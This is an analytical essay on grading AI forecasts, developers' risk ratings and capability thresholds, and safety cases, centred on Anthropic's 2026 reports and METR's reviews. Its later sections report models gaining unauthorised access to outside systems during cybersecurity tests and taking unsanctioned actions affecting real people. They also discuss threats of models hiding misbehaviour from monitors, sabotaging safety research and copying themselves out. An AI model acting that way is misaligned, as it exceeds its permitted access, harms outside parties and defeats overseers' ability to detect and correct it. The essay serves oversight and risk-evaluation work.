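The scenario described something close to the most likely course of events, but the authors' median dates were later, so a pace of 75% also doesn't mean that their beliefs were too aggressive by a quarter. The IMF's growth forecasts raised a similar problem.

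In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by then, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress. The group had moved its expected dates later during 2025 and now moved them sharply earlier. Regular grading had not prevented a large error three months after the last update, but the group's published probabilities made it possible to measure how surprising the result was.

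### Why executives may lean toward early dates

A company's investors pay for what its models might do later. Suppose an AI company will be worth $1 trillion if AI can automate most office work by 2028 and $100 billion if it can't. An investor who gives automation by 2028 a 10% chance should value the company at $190 billion, and one who gives it a 20% chance should value it at $280 billion. An executive who persuades investors to move from 10% to 20% raises the company's value by almost half, and the investment arrives long before anyone can check the forecast. Predicting early dates also helps with hiring, because people may be more willing to take a demanding job if they think the next two years will decide the future of the technology.

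Executives who want export controls or safety rules have a reason to emphasize how soon powerful AI will arrive, while those who want lawmakers to wait have a reason to describe progress as gradual. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and cited "exponential" progress as a warning sign. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

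These motives are a reason to check executives' forecasts, but they aren't evidence that the forecasts are wrong. Executives see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered, so they may have good reason to expect more than outsiders do. Todd's comparison suggests that dismissing their forecasts as sales talk would have been a mistake in this period. Amodei, whose forecast dates were among the earliest, told CBS News that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

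The errors run in both directions partly because the forecasts covered different subjects. Executives were most clearly wrong about how widely people would use AI, such as the share of all code it would write, while outsiders were furthest off on what AI could do on a test or a mathematics problem. A model can learn to solve a hard problem in one training run, but thousands of companies have to change how they work before it writes most of their software. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on customers and still grew faster than most forecasters expected.

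To find out whether executives skew the dates they predict in public, someone would have to compare those dates with the forecasts their companies use internally to plan training runs and buy chips. Economists could make this kind of comparison at the Federal Reserve because it eventually releases its staff's forecasts. If an AI company's internal dates were consistently later than the ones its chief executive gave investors, fundraising would be a likely explanation. If the dates matched, any errors in them would look more like honest misjudgments.

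## Risk ratings and thresholds in developers' reports

AI developers also publish judgments about how dangerous their current models are. Some are risk ratings, such as "very low". Others are findings that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for added precautions. Anthropic has published enough of both for outsiders to follow its judgments, through most of 2026, about how much AI was speeding up its own research.

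### How a rating is made

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff describe how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. They test whether the model is capable enough to do this, list the precautions in place and judge how much risk is left. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it.

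Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low", sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", and help with novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no probability or time period for any of these ratings.

Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next six months and another takes it to mean 0.01%. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the first reader should expect a loss of $100 billion and the second a loss of $1 billion, so they would want very different precautions. But six months without a catastrophe would be 99% likely under the first reading and 99.99% likely under the second, so it would provide little evidence about which was more accurate.

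Anthropic has explained its ratings, but readers still have to guess how large a "significant" risk is. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", meaning that its models did "not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. The wording appears in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

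Ratings can at least show a direction. Anthropic described the risk in another assessment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment (the risk that models act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". But nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

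Risk ratings rest on claims about what a model can do, and some of those claims can be checked within months. A developer could fairly defend the rating itself by replying that any number for an unprecedented catastrophe would be made up, but that defense doesn't apply to the claims that can be checked.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February rating for automated research depended on the claim that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

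METR judged in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%.

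Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the worrying answers also corrects mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other 11 employees had misread the question, their answers would still have counted as reassurance.

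METR also objected to the logic. Ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the overall direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk had been very low. By May the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible report of it automating a field of research, and METR's tests supported the same conclusion. This came close to grading, because METR compared a February claim about the model's abilities with later evidence. The claim held up, even though Anthropic's stated reasons for it were weak.

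METR recommended letting employees give any percentage. An evaluator could then have worked out a Brier score for their answers three months later.

### Twice as fast by which measure?

By the summer, the question was how much AI was accelerating research that people still directed. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 treats the threshold for automated research as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

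- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that continued progress would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling a researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of efficiency gains in one year.

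Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and computing power matter equally, and only the work speeds up, tripling the pace of efficiency gains takes about 3² = 9 times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers would now have to be about ten times as productive to double the pace of overall progress.

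The published figures for Anthropic's acceleration therefore differ widely but don't necessarily conflict. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) report the other figures, which come from METR's study.

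| Measure | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Kwa, citing Anthropic |
| Researchers' output, inferred from the code | More than 2 times | Kwa |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | About 12 times | Brinsa |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |

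The estimate of 12 comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, responds to an earlier survey of this kind. Redwood asked Anthropic either to estimate, using a precisely defined measure, how much AI was speeding up its staff, or to say that it didn't find the survey meaningful.

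### The public and private August reports

Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

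Suppose Anthropic's uncertainty about that figure followed a bell curve around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be 46%, or perhaps 40% if we allow for the company's suspicion that its estimate was too high. Most readers would have taken the public sentence to mean that the chance was close to zero. If the true figure was above 2, a forecast of 40% would get a Brier score of 0.36, and a flat denial, treated as a forecast of 0%, would get 1, the worst possible score.

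Anthropic's public sentence did match its best guess, and a company can't print every doubt. But the doubt Anthropic omitted was about the exact number in its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Another of Anthropic's statements is hard to grade because readers would need to see the trendline it refers to. Before releasing its model Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities in AI research were "on the expected trendline of improvement". That looks doubtful now if the company expected progress to continue at the pace of 2024 and 2025, but it may have been correct if the company already expected faster progress.

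### METR's findings in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses an index that combines the results of many tests. If a developer's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the pace is 1.9 times the old one. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

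Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion also rests on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that these details could help other developers go faster.

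METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

After METR's assessment came out, a pseudonymous AI blogger suggested in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the cause could be a new training method. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't jump then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's jump, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same kind of training a year later.

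Late adoption is a serious alternative explanation for the jump in Anthropic's pace, and some of METR's evidence against it is hidden. Future test scores should help decide between the two explanations. If late adoption explains the jump, the pace should settle at its new level, as OpenAI's did, but it should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 15% above the average, 1.9 times the average would be only 1.65 times the fastest pace, which is below the threshold.

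In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. METR didn't attach a probability to "plausible" either, so its verdict on the July models is not much easier to score than Anthropic's.

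Other outsiders had expected less acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also lists figures from Anthropic's documents that autumn, including at least 1.5 times in one and about 1.7 times in another. The first figure is only a minimum, so it would still have been correct if the real speed-up had been 3 times.

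### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In the first week of November, it warned in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones.

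The declaration doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong, because Anthropic could consistently believe that its July models had fallen just short of a doubling and that later ones would reach it. But the threshold also counts a doubling that the company only expects. An estimate just below a doubling would normally be a reason to expect one soon, unless the company thought progress was about to slow. A reader can't grade the August finding without knowing what Anthropic expected then, and the public wording gives only the speed at the time.

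The November statement similarly omits when Anthropic expected the doubling to appear in its index and how long it expected the doubling to last. Anyone could grade the statement as a forecast if it included both.

### When the threshold changes

Anthropic has changed its definition of the research threshold several times, as the change log in its policy records:

| Date | Definition or change |
|---|---|
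| October 2024 | Models that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | Split in two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities |
| February 2026 | Whole policy rewritten |
| April 2026 | New test for when the threshold is met, with "some substantive changes" |
| July 2026 | AI's help doesn't count if overall progress is steady or slowing |

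The July change deals with a real problem. Suppose researchers run out of easy ideas and progress would fall to half its old pace, but AI tools double it, which brings it back to where it was. Anthropic decided that this doubling shouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and a steady trend gives no reason to expect that. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

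This is a sensible reason, but the new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the August report's assessment date for the company's models. Anyone comparing the February and August findings first has to work out whether the company was answering the same question. The change probably made little difference here, since METR's estimate of about two is for overall progress.

A change to the biology threshold in May 2026 mattered more. The threshold for novel weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models might give such groups significant help but found that they didn't meet the new threshold. The same evidence could have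 led to the opposite finding under the old wording.

Anthropic says the new version better tracks the threat it is worried about. It is also more precise, because it covers only models that a well-funded team could use to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The old wording, "significantly help", might cover almost any good reference tool. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the well-funded team as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new version leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic could have improved the definition and kept the comparison by reporting its August findings under both wordings.

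Abandoning a threshold can also be the right decision. In 2023 Anthropic planned to tighten its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't require those safeguards, and replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing.

### Why declaring a threshold is costly

Let q be the developer's own estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and C the cost of declaring it, in security work, outside reviews and delays. If the developer stays silent about a threshold that the model did cross, outsiders find out with probability d, and the developer then suffers a loss of M. A developer that cares only about these costs declares when

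q × d × M > C

With C = 1, M = 5 and d = 0.2, the expected loss from silence is at most 1, so the developer never gains by declaring. If outsiders would find out 80% of the time (d = 0.8), it declares once q is above 25%. The developer also has a reason to wait for better evidence, since it can always say the matter is still uncertain. A company that cares about preventing the harm in itself will declare earlier.

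The inequality also shows a difficulty in designing thresholds. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change lowers C, so it should make an honest declaration more likely. But if declaring a threshold has few consequences for the developer, the threshold may also do less to reduce the danger.

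When a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic still plans to undertake ambitious security projects, keep a central record of all critical AI development work, and get outside review of its risk reports.

Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because rules are set in advance to prevent people from reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion later.

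Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence against the cynical view, though the circumstances were unusual. METR had just published its doubts, which made it harder to stay silent. A company selling shares also risks legal trouble if it hides an important fact, and investors may welcome the news that its research is accelerating. We can't tell from this case whether a developer would disclose crossing a threshold if that only made it look dangerous.

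### Testing the biology ratings in a laboratory

In 2025, developers treated some biology thresholds as reached as a precaution. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, also without definite proof. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* explains that both levels concern models that can substantially help novices, such as people with an undergraduate science education, make or obtain dangerous weapons.

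Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of the idea behind these ratings. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The tasks were harmless but stood in for the skills that worry biosecurity experts. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

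With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

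The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It didn't test whether the models helped people plan a project or obtain materials, whether trained scientists gained more than novices, or what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

The trial's null result also can't show that the precautionary ratings were mistaken, because Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't predicted that their models would help novices. They had said that they couldn't rule it out. If a developer had instead given a 30% chance that such a trial would find a significant benefit, the forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.09, and scoring the developer's next few dozen forecasts of this kind would have shown whether its caution was well judged.

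### Whether developers revisit old ratings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate one model at a time. When they release a new model, they publish new ratings, much as economic forecasters replace an old forecast. Neither company appears to publish regular comparisons of its earlier ratings with later evidence, and the same seems to be true of Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Other developers have also changed their definitions, which makes it harder to compare their earlier and later ratings. In 2024 OpenAI rated several models "medium" for their ability to persuade people. In April 2025 it removed the "medium" level and the persuasion category from its framework, so readers can't use later ratings to check whether the old ones were too high or too low.

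Google DeepMind sets early-warning alerts below its most serious capability levels. An alert implies that a later model may soon reach the level, so readers could count how often that happened and how long it took. This count assumes that the alerts and levels stay fixed, but DeepMind has revised its framework too.

Anthropic goes further than these companies in reviewing its past work. In its policy, it promises to "openly grade" its progress on planned safety measures. Each risk report must also cover notable changes in its precautions, decisions to use new models internally since the last report, and safety goals the company missed. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to say whether an earlier risk rating was too low, or whether a model it placed below a threshold had actually crossed it.

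## Claims inside safety cases

A risk rating is the conclusion of an argument whose steps are often easier to check than the rating itself. A developer may never learn whether it was right to rate a catastrophic risk "very low", but it can find out in a day whether a filter was running. A safety case sets out each step separately so that others can examine it.

Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A platform's safety case might make the top claim that workers would survive a fire, supported by sub-claims that detectors would sense the fire, pumps would spray water and workers could reach the lifeboats. Test records would be evidence for the sub-claim about pumps, but the argument would also assume that the pumps were set to start automatically. On Piper Alpha the crew had switched them to manual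 to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the controls after the first explosion. One false assumption like this can invalidate the whole case, even if the test records are excellent.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, set out an early argument of this kind for the company's 2025 sabotage rating, as practice for later obligations. By August 2026 the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report had eight numbered claims:

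| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What could test it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to misbehave without being caught) | Experiments in which researchers ask models to hide something |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incidents in use |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that appears in many situations is very unlikely | Later discoveries about the same models |
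| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low | Later discoveries about the same models |
| 5 | The company would probably stop catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to particular situations | Records of whether monitoring ran, and drills |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that appears in many situations | Drills |
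| 7 | The company has considered the right threats | Incidents that fit none of them |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose is low | Attempts that the company catches |

Claims 2 to 6 are estimates of the factors in a simple formula, which Anthropic applies to each type of misalignment:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

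Claim 1 is the assumption most likely to defeat the safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models could hide misbehavior, because much of its evidence is that it has looked for serious misalignment and not found it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that if Claim 1 is true, severe misalignment has a 0.1% chance of occurring and safeguards miss 20% of the harm, and that if Claim 1 is false, those figures are 5% and 80%. The expected loss is then $2 billion if Claim 1 is true and $400 billion if it is false. Somebody who is 95% sure of Claim 1 should expect a loss of about $22 billion. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so more evidence for the other claims would hardly change the total.

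Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less true as models improve. He rejects Claim 6, arguing that misalignment that appears in many situations and is still unknown must already have escaped the company's checks, so the company is unlikely to stop the harm. He also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, and argues that it has dealt with each. He thinks this would be reassuring only if somebody had picked the eight routes as a surprise test after the company designed its safeguards.

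### How soon the claims can be checked

Some claims are factual claims about safeguards, such as that a filter covers certain traffic or that monitoring software reads a certain share of a model's work. Anyone with access can check them the same day, without making a forecast or estimating a probability. Claim 5 depends on many claims like these.

Other claims predict how models will behave in use. If a developer says that serious misbehavior will occur in at most one in a million sessions, it can count the cases for a few months and compare the rate with its prediction. Claim 2 could become a prediction of this kind if Anthropic added a number. The last group of claims, which includes the overall rating, is about catastrophes that nobody has seen, and checking these directly could take centuries.

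Anthropic's two best-documented mistakes concerned claims that it could have checked quickly.

### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected conversations never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and The Next Web gives the number of their exchanges as 133 million.

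Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report about nine months into this period. It later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report never mentioned the platforms, so even a careful reader could not have seen this gap in its argument. The Next Web's account doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the problem. Routine log review could not have revealed it because the setting had also turned off logging, but a harmless test message sent through each channel every week would probably have exposed it in days.

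After the discovery, Anthropic had a model screen every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

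The sample of 30 is the weak point, because finding nothing concerning in 30 random conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about a tenth of the 378 were concerning. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions for this kind of testing work. A malicious contractor's questions would have looked like part of the job, so staff should have read all 378 conversations, which would have taken a few days.

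The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". (This presumably refers to known weapons, since it had already rated the risk from novel ones "low".) It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. AI developers rarely correct an earlier rating in public.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

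Old test runs revealed the other mistake. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and again in April, when it assessed its model Mythos Preview. It also disclosed in April that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. It found three cases of models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment connected them to the real internet. According to the office of US Representative Casar, which wrote to Anthropic, the search began two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and one of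 the three cases had gone undetected since April.

The letter also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which staff found in August because they were collecting records to share with METR. The July search had missed a set of test runs. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. When Anthropic published its rating of "very low" in February, a relevant incident had already happened, and Anthropic did not discover it for about another six months.

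It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents, with no others as bad or worse. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. Even if they were a fair sample, finding all four would only show, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of incidents. They probably weren't a fair sample, because staff already knew about them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off.

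Ten days later the August report raised the misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". That uncertainty is hard to separate from higher risk, because much of the case for a low rating is that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved, and it had just learned that it could miss misbehavior for months. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection, and points out that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly be "very low".

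Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company extended its monitoring to most other internal work by AI agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of good practices.

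### Reviews of the argument

Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section before publication, with access to internal documents and messages. The model took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful, and criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. The review is useful because the model could compare the draft with records that few outsiders will ever see. But Mythos 5 was also one of the models assessed in the section, so its review is worth very little if Claim 1 is false and the model can mislead people without being caught.

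METR reviewed the same section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. METR reached a similar verdict on the section about research acceleration, for which it had much more private data.

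METR (2026) had also questioned an earlier version of the argument in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR doubted the strength of some of the reasoning and the assessment of the model's behavior. Anthropic had by then given METR a revised report, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but must take the facts about safeguards on trust. If METR had reviewed the February report this way, it could not have discovered the missing filters. Its agreement in October is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's reasoning than for the facts behind it.

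### What a quiet year proves

Developers may be tempted to cite the absence of any catastrophe as evidence for their ratings. The evidence is weaker than it seems. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. This is the source of the rule of thumb that n quiet trials rule out only risks above about 3/n. If one year counts as one trial, 30 quiet years rule out only an annual risk above about 10%. (The approximation fails for a single year, but the exact formula shows that one quiet year rules out only an annual risk above 95%.)

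A developer might answer by counting each conversation as a trial, but this lowers only the risk per trial, not the risk for the year. If conversations are independent, a billion of them without a catastrophe put the risk of each below three in a billion. But if people have another billion conversations next year, that limit still allows an average of three catastrophes. The conversations also aren't independent, because the same model takes part in all of them, and next year's model will be different.

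Anthropic's August report estimates the risk that a well-resourced group develops and releases a novel biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, the company puts the chance that a given group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade are ten times higher, which would fit about ten groups.

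Publishing these numbers is better than writing "low", because critics can dispute each factor. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, especially if it includes accidental release. But a decade without such an attack would hardly help to choose between the two ends of the range. Although they differ by a factor of 400, a decade without an attack would be at least 98% likely at either end.

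### Counting near misses

Engineers in other industries learn about rare disasters from near misses, which happen more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, such as the failure of a backup generator, its staff calculate the chance that it would have led to damage to the reactor core. Events with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance count as accident precursors, and those above 1 in 1,000 count as significant precursors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

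An earlier incident at the same plant shows why precursors matter. In 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they realized the mistake in time. In 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

The regulator's first large study of precursors covered 1969 to 1979 and implied one case of severe core damage every 200 to 600 years of reactor operation. A 1975 official risk study had estimated one core meltdown about every 20,000 years. The nuclear industry argued that the new figure was much too high, and the calculation depends on judgments about how each event might have continued. Even so, the study used a single decade of operation to produce serious evidence against the old estimate.

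In the 1980s, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers said about 1 in 100. Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight. Around 2011, near the end of the program, NASA's safety analysts recalculated the risk of the earliest flights. They started with their current risk model, removed the improvements made since 1981, and included dangers that engineers had discovered along the way. They concluded that the risk on those flights had been roughly 1 in 10.

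The 24 successful flights before Challenger were poor evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, they ruled out only a per-flight risk of failure above about 12%, and a shuttle with a 1 in 10 risk would have had about an 8% chance of completing all 24. The near misses were much more informative. On seven of those flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, and the failure of one such seal destroyed Challenger.

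AI developers could use the same method. If a developer has 20 near misses in a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the annual risk from such events is about 2%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to estimate. Engineers can test how often a reactor's pipes and pumps fail, but nobody has comparable data on what an AI model would do after escaping from a test environment, so any figure would be a rough judgment. Even without that figure, a developer can count its near misses and see whether they are becoming more frequent.

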